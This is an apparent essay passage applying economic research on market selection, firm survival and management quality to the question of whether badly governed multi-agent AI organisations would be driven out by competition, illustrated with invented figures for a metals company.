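Combining these costs and benefits gives a condition for survival. A divided organisation can hold its own against a united rival if its advantage from size or specialisation is greater than the extra cost of its conflicts. If G is the gain from size and specialisation and C is the cost of conflict and communication, the condition is

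G(divided) − C(divided) ≥ G(united) − C(united).

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends a similar calculation for builders, who can compare two designs that differ by one agent and ask whether the extra agent brings in more than it costs.

Specialisation can cause conflict. Shah noted that AI services optimised for separate tasks would probably have conflicts of interest. Dai saw the same trade-off for a workforce of computer emulations of people, since choosing the best person for each task means employing people with different values. He thought copies of an AGI could probably specialise without this problem. The table uses invented monthly figures to compare three metals companies with one run by a single generalist agent.

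| | Gain from having several agents | Communication | Conflict | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with conflicting aims | $50,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Identical generalists with one aim | $25,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Specialists with one aim | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The divided company is better off than the single agent and the identical generalists, so competition with either would favour it despite its internal conflict. Only the united specialists do the same work at lower cost. If nobody has yet found a way to train specialists that share an aim, the divided company may be the strongest in its market. Once a rival has such specialists, the divided company will be $20,000 a month worse off than that rival.

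## How losses turn into disappearance

Suppose a divided company and a united one each start with half of the funds in a market. The united company's funds grow by 10 per cent a period and the divided company's by 7 per cent. After t periods, the divided company has (1.07/1.10)^t times as much as its rival. Its share of the total falls to 1 per cent when this ratio reaches 1/99, which happens after

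t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.07) ≈ 166 periods.

Even then it would not have closed, and after 166 periods its funds would be about 75,000 times what it started with. A small market share leads to exit only if a company needs some minimum amount to operate, such as the $600,000 the metals company needs. Suppose the metals company and a united rival start with $1,000,000 each and their market does not grow, so their combined funds stay at $2,000,000 while the ratio between them changes as before. The metals company's funds then drop below $600,000 after 31 periods, when it still has almost 30 per cent of the market.

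| Length of a period | Falls to 1% of the market (166 periods) | Falls below $600,000 in the fixed market (31 periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 166 years | 31 years |
| Month | 14 years | 2 years 7 months |
| Week | 3 years 2 months | 7 months |

A period is the time a company takes to earn a return and reinvest it. An AI organisation that trades all day could reinvest every week, but this speeds up selection only if the gap in growth per period stays as wide. Growth of 10 and 7 per cent a year equals about 0.18 and 0.13 per cent a week, so the fall to 1 per cent still takes 166 years.

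Extra starting funds delay the decline but don't stop it. If the divided company starts with twice its rival's funds, it takes 191 periods to fall to a 1 per cent share, and each further doubling adds another 25 periods. New capital can stop the decline. An owner who adds 3 per cent to the company's funds every period raises its growth to 10 per cent, and its share never falls. Friedman allowed for this exception, since he thought outside money could keep an unprofitable firm going. A large software company could support a badly governed AI subsidiary this way for years.

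### When prices respond

The economist Sidney Winter turned the argument about retained earnings into a formal model of how firms innovate, grow and die, and developed it with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book. As Blume and Easley describe the model, prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable. The firms that use it grow fastest and come to dominate. The example of 10 and 7 per cent works the same way, because the gap between the two figures never changes.

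Nelson and Winter warned that market conditions could change which decision rules are most profitable. Tjalling Koopmans had made a related complaint in 1957, arguing that economists who believe in profit maximisation because of natural selection should model the selection and not just assume its result.

Blume and Easley (2002) built such a model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. Each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or invest in other firms. Every period the owner sells the firm's output, spends some of the revenue on himself and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Prices adjust until everything is sold.

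Survival in this model depends on the firm's return multiplied by its owner's discount factor. The discount factor is the weight the owner gives to the next period relative to this one, so a more patient owner has a higher factor. In the simplest version of the model, owners reinvest a share of revenue equal to their discount factor. Suppose a united company earns $1.20 for each dollar it invests and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of that revenue, so its funds grow by 8 per cent a period. A divided company that earns only $1.15 but reinvests 95 per cent grows by about 9 per cent a period and eventually drives the united company out.

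If the owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out a rival that has the same technology and keeps making less profit. But the only maker of a product cannot disappear in this model, however badly it is run, because the price of its product rises without limit as its output shrinks, and this restores its profits.

Price changes can also eliminate efficient firms. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into two products, X and Y.

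| Output from one unit of input | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Firm 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. With 100 units of input, Firm 3 makes 90 of X and 15 of Y, but Firms 1 and 2 could make about 90 of X and 20 of Y if they split the same input 89 to 11. Firms 3 and 4 disappear when customers will replace one product with the other, but they are the only firms left when customers want X and Y in nearly fixed proportions, because Firms 1 and 2 disappear instead.

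The efficient firms fail because their profits swing too widely. After a good period, Firm 1 can afford to make too much X. The price of X collapses, Firm 1 makes a large loss, and Firm 2 then does the same with Y. Firms 3 and 4 make a more even mix, so the swings hurt them less. Large swings are costly because retained earnings compound. A firm that gains 50 per cent and then loses 50 per cent has three-quarters of what it started with. If two such firms had their good periods at opposite times, they would lose nothing by pooling their funds and dividing them equally before each period. Blume and Easley likewise find that Firms 3 and 4 would disappear if Firms 1 and 2 merged.

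A new entrant may not be able to correct this. In Blume and Easley's simulations of a market with only Firms 3 and 4, an entrepreneur who discovers Firm 1's technology loses everything, even if he starts with a third of all the capital.

These examples make precise Kirzner's objection that badly run firms help set the prices on which selection depends. They do not show how often this happens, and they work only if customers will hardly substitute one product for another. They also exclude outside investors, who would not invest in a firm just before a bad period they could foresee.

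With outside investors, the result depends on what they believe. If they all have correct expectations, they never fund badly run firms, so there are none for selection to remove. If their expectations differ, some may fund badly run firms by mistake. Blume and Easley found cases in which the mistaken investors grew richer and kept such firms alive indefinitely. They concluded that the argument for market selection is even weaker with capital markets than without them.

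### Profit and survival

A company that makes money on average can still fail through a run of bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose earnings vary at random and which fails when its capital runs out. If it earns an average of m a month and pays its owners a smaller steady amount, w, the probability that it never fails is

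1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where y is its initial slack and s is the variance of its monthly earnings. If w is as large as m, the firm is sure to fail.

The metals company would add $30,000 a month to its account if its agents didn't waste $20,000 of it. Suppose its monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $100,000, so s is 10 billion.

| | Average monthly addition to funds | Initial slack | Chance of never failing |
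|---|---|---|---|
| Divided company | $10,000 | $400,000 | 55% |
| United company | $30,000 | $400,000 | 91% |
| Divided company with more slack | $10,000 | $1,200,000 | 91% |

Good governance triples the monthly addition, which improves the chance of survival exactly as much as tripling the slack does. A rich but divided organisation can therefore be as likely to survive as a poor but united one.

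Dutta and Radner's main result is that a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually. They define profit as the expected value of all future payments to the owners, with later payments counting for less. Each extra dollar kept in the firm adds less to this value than the one before. Above some level of capital, the owners gain more by taking a dollar out than by leaving it in, so they withdraw everything above that level. The firm's capital therefore never exceeds that level, and a long enough series of losses eventually uses it all up.

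Suppose a company pays its owners everything above $400,000 of slack. Each month it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $100,000, so it earns $20,000 a month on average. Four losing months in a row will ruin it however much slack it starts with, and the chance of that in any given four months is 2.56 per cent. Its chance of lasting ten years is therefore at most 46 per cent, and its chance of lasting fifty years is at most 2 per cent. A company that instead pays its owners a steady amount below its average earnings has no ceiling on its capital, and it has some chance of lasting for ever.

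Dutta and Radner show that investors will fund a firm that does not maximise profit if firms differ enough in how productive they could be. Suppose investors can get payments worth $1.10 elsewhere for every dollar they put in. A firm that could return $1.30 can give up as much as 20 cents of that and still attract them. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time almost none of the survivors will have been maximising profit, even if more firms keep entering.

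The theorem compares ways of paying owners, so it does not show that bad governance helps a firm survive. The table shows that when two companies make the same payments, the better-governed one is more likely to survive. But selection acts on both governance and payments, so a badly governed company with a cautious owner may outlive a well-governed one whose owner takes out all the spare cash. The eventual failure may also take centuries, because the proof shows only that the expected time to failure is finite.

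Firms large enough to affect prices have another way to survive. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that such a firm can gain an advantage by giving up some of its own profit if this harms its competitors more. He called this behaviour spiteful. Suppose two firms sell the same metal, and their profit on each tonne is $120 minus $1 for every tonne the two firms sell in total.

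| | Profit per tonne | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sells 40 tonnes | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Firm A sells 50 tonnes, Firm B sells 40 | $30 | $1,500 | $1,200 |

If Firm A gives up $100 and this causes Firm B to lose $400, Firm A becomes less likely to survive than it was before, but more likely to survive than Firm B. Unlike the attacker in Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the firm in Schaffer's model does not need higher profits later to come out ahead of its rival. A firm too small to affect the market price cannot harm its rival this way.

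### Which investors survive

Mistaken investors can keep a badly run firm alive, so the firm's survival may depend on whether those investors survive. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that when investors are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where investors can bet on every outcome. Survival in these economies depends only on investors' beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk.

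Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, illustrate the process with traders who each invest in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose two equally rich and equally patient traders bet on whether the price of copper will rise by buying tickets that pay $1 if they are right. The true chance of a rise is 50 per cent. One trader knows this, and the other believes it is 60 per cent. The price of a ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a ticket on a rise initially costs 55 cents. If copper rises, the mistaken trader's share of the two traders' combined wealth grows from 50 to 54.5 per cent. If it doesn't, the share falls to 44.4 per cent. After one period with a rise and one without, the mistaken trader's wealth has fallen by 4 per cent relative to the other's. At this average rate, the mistaken trader's share takes about 225 periods to fall from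 50 to 1 per cent.

The survival index combines accuracy with patience. For a trader with discount factor β, it is

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each outcome, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. It measures how far they are from the true probabilities, and it is zero only if they match exactly. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

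Suppose the mistaken trader is the more patient of the two.

| | Belief | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken but patient | 60% | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |
| Correct but impatient | 50% | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |

The mistaken trader has the higher index, so the correct trader vanishes. She bets well but consumes too much of her wealth. Her share of the wealth takes about 430 periods on average to fall from half to 1 per cent. To survive, she would need a discount factor of at least 0.96. As she disappears, the ticket's price moves towards 60 cents and stays wrong, because nobody with enough money is left to correct it.

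Equally bad traders need not eliminate each other. If an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and two equally patient traders believe the chance is 60 per cent and 40 per cent, their indices are the same. Neither vanishes, and Blume and Easley show that each will repeatedly hold almost all the wealth.

### Why it must be possible to bet against a mistake

An accurate trader gains on a mistaken one by betting against him, but incomplete markets can prevent this. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money every period. One trader knows this, and the other believes the asset triples it. They are equally patient, and both can buy the asset, but neither can bet on its return.

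The optimist saves more because he expects to earn more. His money really only doubles, but so does the other trader's, and the optimist has invested more of it. The accurate trader's share of their wealth at date t is

1 ÷ (1 + (3/2)^(t − 1)).

She has half at date 1, 40 per cent at date 2 and less than 1 per cent by date 13. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example to produce this result. But they also built a more complicated version in which adding an asset that pays out in only one outcome reverses the result, so the optimist vanishes.

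For most AI organisations, the relevant markets are probably incomplete. Someone who notices that the metals company's agents work against one another cannot easily buy a ticket that pays out if the company fails. The company's owner may also overestimate its prospects and keep reinvesting money that a better-informed owner would withdraw, in which case the company would grow because of the owner's mistake.

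### Growth, luck and feedback

Later economists found that complete markets alone do not guarantee the result. Blume and Easley's theorem also assumes an upper limit on the economy's total resources. Kogan and colleagues (2017) found in *Market Selection* that selection still works if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result cannot be extended much further. Otherwise, survival depends on how the size of a trader's forecasting errors compares with attitudes to risk.

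Differences in traders' preferences can also overturn the result in a growing economy. In another of Blume and Easley's 2008 examples, each trader values consumption c at c^δ/δ, and growth at a rate g adds δ × ln(1 + g) to the trader's survival index. If a trader believes an event has a 60 per cent chance when the true chance is 50, his relative entropy lowers his index by 0.0204. But if his δ is 0.5 and resources grow by 5 per cent a period, growth raises it by 0.0244. He therefore drives out an equally patient, accurate trader whose δ is almost zero. The value he gets from each extra unit of consumption falls more slowly than hers, so he is more willing to put off consumption until the economy is richer. If both had the same δ, growth would help them equally and the accurate trader would win.

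Luck is harder to rule out. In 1991 Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that reckless traders could survive as a group even though each one was likely to fail, because a few would become very rich. Suppose 1,000 reckless companies each have an even chance of gaining 60 per cent or losing 50 per cent in every period. Their total funds grow by 5 per cent a period on average. Yet a company with equal numbers of gains and losses shrinks by 20 per cent every two periods, and after 100 periods it has about a seventy-thousandth of its starting funds. A few lucky companies can keep the total growing for a while, but eventually they shrink too. Blume and Easley show that for any fixed number of traders, the reckless group's share of wealth ends up close to zero.

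Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, finds that lucky traders can drive out skilled ones in an economy with a continuum of traders, a mathematical idealisation of a very large market. Some traders will hold beliefs that happen to fit whatever occurs, and depending on attitudes to risk, they can displace traders whose beliefs were accurate from the start. Prices still become efficient, so they reflect the correct odds even when the skilled traders disappear. If thousands of AI organisations started with different fixed policies, the survivors might similarly include many whose policies happened to suit the conditions they met.

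Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, drops the assumption that the truth is independent of what traders believe. In his example, one trader gives an outcome a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 40 per cent. Its true chance is 60 per cent while the first trader has at least half of the consumption, and 40 per cent otherwise. Whichever trader gains first makes his belief true and then usually drives out the other, so who survives depends largely on the starting state.

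Something similar could happen with governance. If most AI organisations answer customers within seconds, customers may come to expect it, and an organisation whose agents stop to check one another's work will lose business. If most take a day, an organisation might be able to run the same checks without losing any business.

### From traders to AI organisations

Blume and Easley's theorems concern individual traders with consistent beliefs, so applying them to groups of AI agents is an inference. It has some basis, because the market responds to what a trader does with its money, not to how it decides, and the same should be true of a group. But a group whose members disagree differs from a single trader whose beliefs are consistent but wrong.

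Suppose the purchasing and treasury agents each invest half of the metals company's account every month, at the same market prices, and then pool the results. As before, the purchasing agent puts the chance that copper will rise at 70 per cent, and the treasury agent puts it at 40 per cent. If each invests in proportion to its belief, the company's combined bets match those of a single trader who puts the chance at 55 per cent. The table shows how far each estimate is from the true probability.

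| Relative entropy if the true chance is | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent alone (70%) | 0.087 | 0 |
| Treasury agent alone (40%) | 0.020 | 0.184 |
| Both together (55%) | 0.005 | 0.047 |

If the true chance is 50 per cent, the divided company is better placed to survive than a company run by either agent alone, because the two agents' errors partly cancel. If it is 70 per cent, a company run by the purchasing agent alone would win. Selection works against error in a company's overall position, which disagreement between its agents can reduce or increase.

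A closer parallel to the veto rule is Scott Condie's work, described by Blume and Easley, on traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each choice by the worst case. A company in which every agent has a veto behaves similarly because it accepts a trade only if the trade looks good on every forecast. Condie found that a worst-case trader can survive by not betting if the economy's total resources never vary. If they do vary, someone has to bear the risk and earns a return for it. Accurate traders who take that risk then drive out the worst-case trader if the truth lies well inside the range that trader considers. A veto might therefore protect a company in a steady market but slowly ruin it in a risky one.

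Waste fits the survival index more directly than disagreement does. An organisation that wastes 2 per cent of its funds each period loses about as much growth as a trader who thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening when the true chance is 50 per cent.

If the inference from traders to groups holds, we can expect market selection to remove a badly governed AI organisation under the following conditions.

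1. Its governance makes its funds grow more slowly, after counting any benefit from specialisation or from errors that cancel out.
2. A better-governed rival exists and sells something that customers will accept instead.
3. The rival keeps its advantage as prices and customers' expectations change.
4. The rival's owners leave enough money in the business to match the other organisation's reinvestment and to survive runs of bad luck.
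5. No owner or mistaken investor keeps making up the badly governed organisation's losses.
6. Rivals can profit from its mistakes, either by betting against it or by taking its customers.
7. It cannot stay ahead by harming its rivals more than it harms itself.
8. It needs some minimum amount of money or business to operate, so that a shrinking share eventually forces it to close.
9. Its poor governance lasts long enough for the gap in growth to take effect. If that takes years, its owner could replace every agent in it first.

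## Whether badly governed firms disappear in practice

Nobody has yet followed a population of AI organisations for long enough to see which ones close, but economists have followed human firms for decades. They have found that efficiency varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove the badly run ones.

### Efficiency gaps that last

Economists usually measure efficiency by total factor productivity, the output a business gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Syverson's comparison of factories within narrowly defined American industries, reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), found that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry made on average 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five in China and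 India.

Individual factories move up and down the productivity ranking over time. Studies find that 60 to 80 per cent of a producer's productivity advantage or disadvantage typically carries over from one year to the next. If 70 per cent carries over (measured in logarithms), a factory that is now 1.92 times as productive as a rival should be about 1.4 times as productive after two years and 1.1 times after five. Part of this apparent catching-up is probably measurement error that disappears the next year. But some less productive factories do improve, and the gap in the industry stays wide because others fall behind.

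Syverson also reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry economists have studied. Selection therefore works in the direction Alchian and Friedman expected, but too weakly to close the gap.

These figures do not measure governance directly. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so it also reflects skilled workers, better machines and luck. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2015) compared the common ways of estimating it for American factories and found that the differences between factories are large whichever method is used, though their size varies.

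The productivity gap between firms also changes as an industry develops. Data for the whole American private sector show that when many new firms enter an industry within three years, differences in output per worker first widen and productivity growth slows. In the following period the differences narrow and growth picks up. The pattern is stronger in high-technology industries, and it is what one would expect if firms try many methods and the worse ones then disappear or improve. A new market of AI organisations might therefore contain many bad forms of governance for some years, even if selection worked well.

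### Survival depends on profit

An efficient firm may still fail if customers prefer what its rivals sell. Suppose two metals companies each spend $100,000 a month. The first sells 100 tonnes at $1,100 a tonne, for a profit of $10,000. The second sells only 90 tonnes because its agents duplicate each other's work, but customers trust its quality certificates and pay $1,300 a tonne, so its profit is $17,000.

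| | Tonnes delivered | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United company | 100 | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Divided company | 90 | $117,000 | $17,000 |

The united company is more efficient by weight, while the divided one is more efficient by revenue and has the better chance of surviving.

Most studies of survival can observe only revenue. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) used industries, such as ready-mixed concrete and plywood, for which each producer's quantities and prices were known. It found that producers with high physical productivity tend to charge less, whereas those with high revenue productivity tend to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed together the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. The paper also found that demand mattered more than efficiency in deciding which producers closed.

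This result makes selection against waste look stronger, because efficiency improves a firm's chances of survival more than the revenue figures had suggested. But it also means that a firm with a strong brand or loyal customers can survive despite a great deal of internal conflict.

### Management scores

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on their management. Interviewers questioned managers at each firm and rated it from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as whether it tracked its performance and how it decided on promotions. To check the scores, different interviewers questioned different managers at other plants of the same firms, and the two sets of results agreed closely.

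Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive. The survey has since reached over 12,000 firms in 35 countries, and PEDL (2017), a research programme's summary of the results, reports the same associations. These are only correlations, and decline may cause bad management if a firm's best managers leave before it fails. The scores also cover only monitoring, targets and incentives, which are meant to get people to work towards the same goals, and do not show whether people actually do so.

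Bloom and Van Reenen nevertheless found a long tail of very badly managed firms. About half of that tail was associated with weak competition and a family rule that the eldest son becomes chief executive. Family firms with outside chief executives scored slightly better than other firms, and those that chose one from among all the relatives were no worse than average, so family ownership was not itself the problem. Under the eldest-son rule, a family chooses its chief executive before anyone knows whether he can do the job. A developer that always put its own newest model in charge of its AI organisations, without testing any alternative, would be following a similar rule.

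Competition could be linked to good management because badly managed firms close or because their managers work harder. In theory, competition could either increase or reduce managers' effort. Managers who fear bankruptcy have more reason to work hard, but competition also lowers profit margins, which weakens the incentive for managers who are paid a share of the profits. The survey could not separate these effects.

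More recent data suggest that competition also affects firm size. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) found that larger firms tend to have more structured management, and that this relationship is stronger in countries with more open markets. They suggest that competition allows well-managed firms to expand. In that case, badly managed firms would lose market share without necessarily closing.

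### Debt and lenient lenders

American road haulage is a test of what happens when competition arrives suddenly. From 1935 a federal commission controlled hauliers' licences, routes and rates, so a haulier with inflated costs could still earn a normal return. The commission began to relax its rules in 1977, and Congress loosened them much further in 1980. By one estimate, these changes had cut rates by 25 to 35 per cent by 1985. About 15,000 firms entered the industry between 1980 and 1985, and about 7,500 left.

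Zingales (1998), in *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest?*, asked whether the efficient carriers were the ones that survived. He used each carrier's debt before deregulation to predict its fate afterwards, so that debts a firm ran up while failing would not be mistaken for the cause of its failure. Carriers with more debt were less likely to survive, even when he allowed for several measures of efficiency. Debt seems to have hurt them by limiting what they could invest and lowering the prices they could afford to charge. Carriers with weaknesses that the efficiency measures missed may also have borrowed more in the first place.

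The effect was stronger among carriers that combine small loads, which face less competition because newcomers need a costly network of terminals. In the market for full loads, one driver with one lorry can compete.

Debt continued to matter after the industry had adjusted. *Capital Structure Choices and Survival in a Deregulated Environment* (Francia, Kuiate and colleagues, 2013) studied 795 privately owned full-load carriers between 1989 and 2003. The survivors' earnings covered their interest payments 5.69 times on average, against 3.21 times for the firms that failed. The survivors were also more profitable for their size, so debt was not the only factor that mattered; performance did too. Only 137 of the 2,246 annual records came from firms that failed, so these estimates are less certain than the sample size suggests.

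Carriers often cut their rates to raise cash for the next loan payment, according to Francia and colleagues. An indebted company can thus weaken itself and its rivals without the deliberate aggression of predatory pricing. If two metals companies with equally good governance faced the same fall in prices, the one with more debt would probably be the one to close.

Lenders can also keep a bad firm alive. In 2008, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap used the term "zombies" for otherwise insolvent borrowers and showed that large Japanese banks had kept lending to them. Healthy firms in the same industries invested less and hired fewer people, and productivity was lower where zombies were common.

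Later work on Europe supports part of this account. Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini found in 2022 that Italian banks short of capital had been less likely to cut off credit to unviable firms during the euro crisis. Their lending lowered the failure rate of unviable firms and raised that of healthy ones, so competition was less effective at removing the unviable firms. But it had a negligible effect on the growth of healthier firms. In 2024, Viral Acharya and colleagues reported that cheap credit to weak European firms had kept excess capacity in their industries, where fewer firms entered or left and prices were lower.

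Lower prices hurt well-run firms, which have to match them. An AI organisation with generous investors could similarly keep its prices low for years, and a better-governed rival without such backing might close first.

### Takeovers and new managers

Firms can also improve without closing. A buyer may take over a badly run firm and change how it works, the owners may replace its managers, or the managers may copy a rival's methods.

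In a 2015 paper, Serguey Braguinsky and three colleagues, including Syverson, studied takeovers in the Japanese cotton-spinning industry around 1900. The acquired mills were about as efficient as the buyers' own mills while running, but made less money because they held too much stock and left their machines idle too often. After more profitable firms bought them, they held less stock and used their machines more, which raised both productivity and profit. Such a buyer could fix a problem like the metals company's overfilled warehouse.

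Other takeovers are in effect closures. Ovtchinnikov (2011) studied mergers in American industries after deregulation and found that both the buyers and the firms they bought had performed poorly and had much unused capacity. Buyers paid smaller premiums than usual, and more of the deals involved bankrupt firms. He concluded that these mergers were a way of shrinking the industry. The number of takeovers therefore does not show how many badly run firms have improved.

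The threat of a takeover might discipline managers even if no takeover happens. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) tested this with 30 state laws, passed between 1985 and 1991, that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws made anyone who bought a large stake in a firm wait three to five years before merging with it or selling its assets. Buyers often relied on such sales to repay what they had borrowed for the takeover.

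Each firm was subject to the takeover law of the state where it was incorporated, and most firms in the sample had their headquarters in a different state. Giroud and Mueller could therefore compare firms in the same industry and local economy but under different takeover laws. Their data covered 10,960 firms from 1976 to 1995.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

H = Σ sᵢ²,

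where sᵢ is the market share of firm i. Ten equal firms give an index of 0.1, and two equal firms give 0.5, so a higher number means less competition. They then estimated the effect of a law on a firm's return on assets as

β₁ + β₃H,

where β₁ is the effect in an extremely competitive industry and β₃ shows how the effect changes as competition weakens.

| Industries | Change in return on assets after the law |
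|---|---|
| All | −0.6 percentage points |
| Least competitive fifth | −1.5 percentage points |
| Most competitive fifth | −0.1 percentage points |

The average return was about 7.4 per cent, so a fall of 1.5 points is large. In highly competitive industries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell by 0.67 per cent in the least competitive third of industries and did not change significantly in the most competitive third.

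Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose at firms in the less competitive industries, which suggests that managers stopped haggling. Economists call this the "quiet life". The managers do not seem to have used their freedom to build empires, since their firms did not invest more or buy more companies. An agent that approves every request because refusing takes more work would cause losses similar to those from the quiet life, whereas the purchasing agent that buys for tonnage is closer to an empire builder.

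Giroud and Mueller got similar results when they included only firms present throughout 1981 to 1995. The closure of badly run firms therefore cannot explain why firms in competitive industries did well. Competition seems to have kept their managers working.

Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon reported in 2017 that laws of this type had no discernible effect on the number of hostile takeovers, which is an important objection to this test. The laws may still have made managers feel safer, but if they did not, something else must explain the fall in profits.

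Giroud and Mueller's *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, which does not depend on the laws, also found that firms with weak governance had lower productivity and value only in uncompetitive industries. Activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes, were more likely to target those firms. Investors thus supplied some of the pressure that competitors did not. If one AI organisation dominated its market, the quality of its governance would depend mostly on whether its owners pressed for improvements.

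The choice of a new chief executive can have a large effect on a firm's profits. In a 2007 study, Morten Bennedsen and colleagues used Danish records to compare family successors with outsiders. To isolate the effect of the choice, they used the sex of the departing head's firstborn child. Firms were more likely to appoint a relative if that child was a son, and the child's sex should not otherwise affect profits. They estimated that choosing a relative lowered the return on assets by at least four percentage points.

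Boards do not always replace the right people. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A fall in an industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance that a firm would dismiss its chief executive, even though no single executive controls how a whole industry performs. The metals company's owner could make the same mistake by replacing the treasury agent after a general fall in metal prices.

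Imitation is slower than either. Bloom and Van Reenen give the example of Japanese lean manufacturing, which Western firms first resisted and then adopted gradually, beginning with carmakers. Distance seems to be part of the reason. In 2019, Bloom and another group of colleagues reported on a survey of about 35,000 American factories. Management scores had risen in places where a very large new plant had opened, apparently because neighbouring factories learned from it.

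### Why Indian mills had not changed

If better practices raise profits, it is puzzling that so many firms do without them. Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts investigated this in an experiment on large textile firms in India, published in 2013. They gave a randomly chosen group of plants free consulting, with a month of diagnosis and then four months of help introducing 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. A control group received only the diagnosis.

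Productivity in the plants that received the help rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Quality improved and inventories fell, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The experiment covered only 28 plants belonging to 17 firms, so the exact figure is uncertain. But because the help was assigned at random, the experiment is much better evidence that management affects productivity than a correlation would be.

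The main obstacle had been a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. An owner who thought his cloth was as good as his neighbours' saw no reason to start recording defects.

Badly run mills could survive competition from well-run ones for many years because the better-run firms could not easily expand. Owners feared theft and trusted only relatives to manage a mill, so a family with few sons ran few mills, however good its methods were. Tariffs also protected badly run mills by keeping out foreign cloth.

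An AI organisation that can copy its manager would not need a son to run each new branch, so it could open one as soon as it had the money. This should make selection faster than it was among the mills. However, copying managers would not fix the lack of information. The metals company's owner might see a disappointing monthly profit and blame the price of copper, without finding out that two agents had bought the same 50 tonnes.

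Firms may also keep bad practices for reasons other than ignorance. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that an improvement may cost more than it earns, that managers may avoid the effort, and that practices that suit one firm may not suit another. Some established firms may also be unable to change, in which case better management spreads only as new firms replace them.

### How much comes from repair

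Economists can split an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from firms improving and the part that comes from firms being replaced. If the weakest of three metals companies closes and a newcomer takes its place, any productivity gain from the change belongs to the second part.

| | Market share before | Market share after | Productivity before | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
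| Company A | 50% | 55% | 100 | 110 |
| Company B | 30% | 25% | 80 | 84 |
| Company C | 20% | – | 60 | – |
| Company D | – | 20% | – | 90 |

The industry's average productivity, weighted by market share, rose from 86 to 99.5. If A and B had kept their old shares, their improvements would have added 6.2 points. Replacing C with D added 6 points, and the shift of business from B to A added the remaining 1.3.

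In 2001, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within continuing factories accounted for about 48 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity. The replacement of closing factories by new ones accounted for 26 per cent, and shifts of business between continuing factories for another 26 per cent. The last figure comes mostly from factories that improved and expanded at the same time, and a different calculation would count much of it as improvement within factories.

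In American retailing, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in 2006 that almost all the growth in output per worker in the 1990s came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones. Many of these replacements happened within chains, which opened new shops and closed old ones, so they did not require any company to fail. An owner of several AI organisations could likewise switch off one team of agents and start another.

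Across the whole economy, improvement by existing firms seems to matter more. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow concluded in 2019 that most American productivity growth between 1983 and 2013 came from existing firms, mainly from improvements to their own products. They inferred this from job creation and loss, so the result depends on their model of how innovation changes employment. None of these calculations isolates governance, because a factory that buys a better machine counts as improved even if its managers are still in conflict.

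### The attack on Hugging Face

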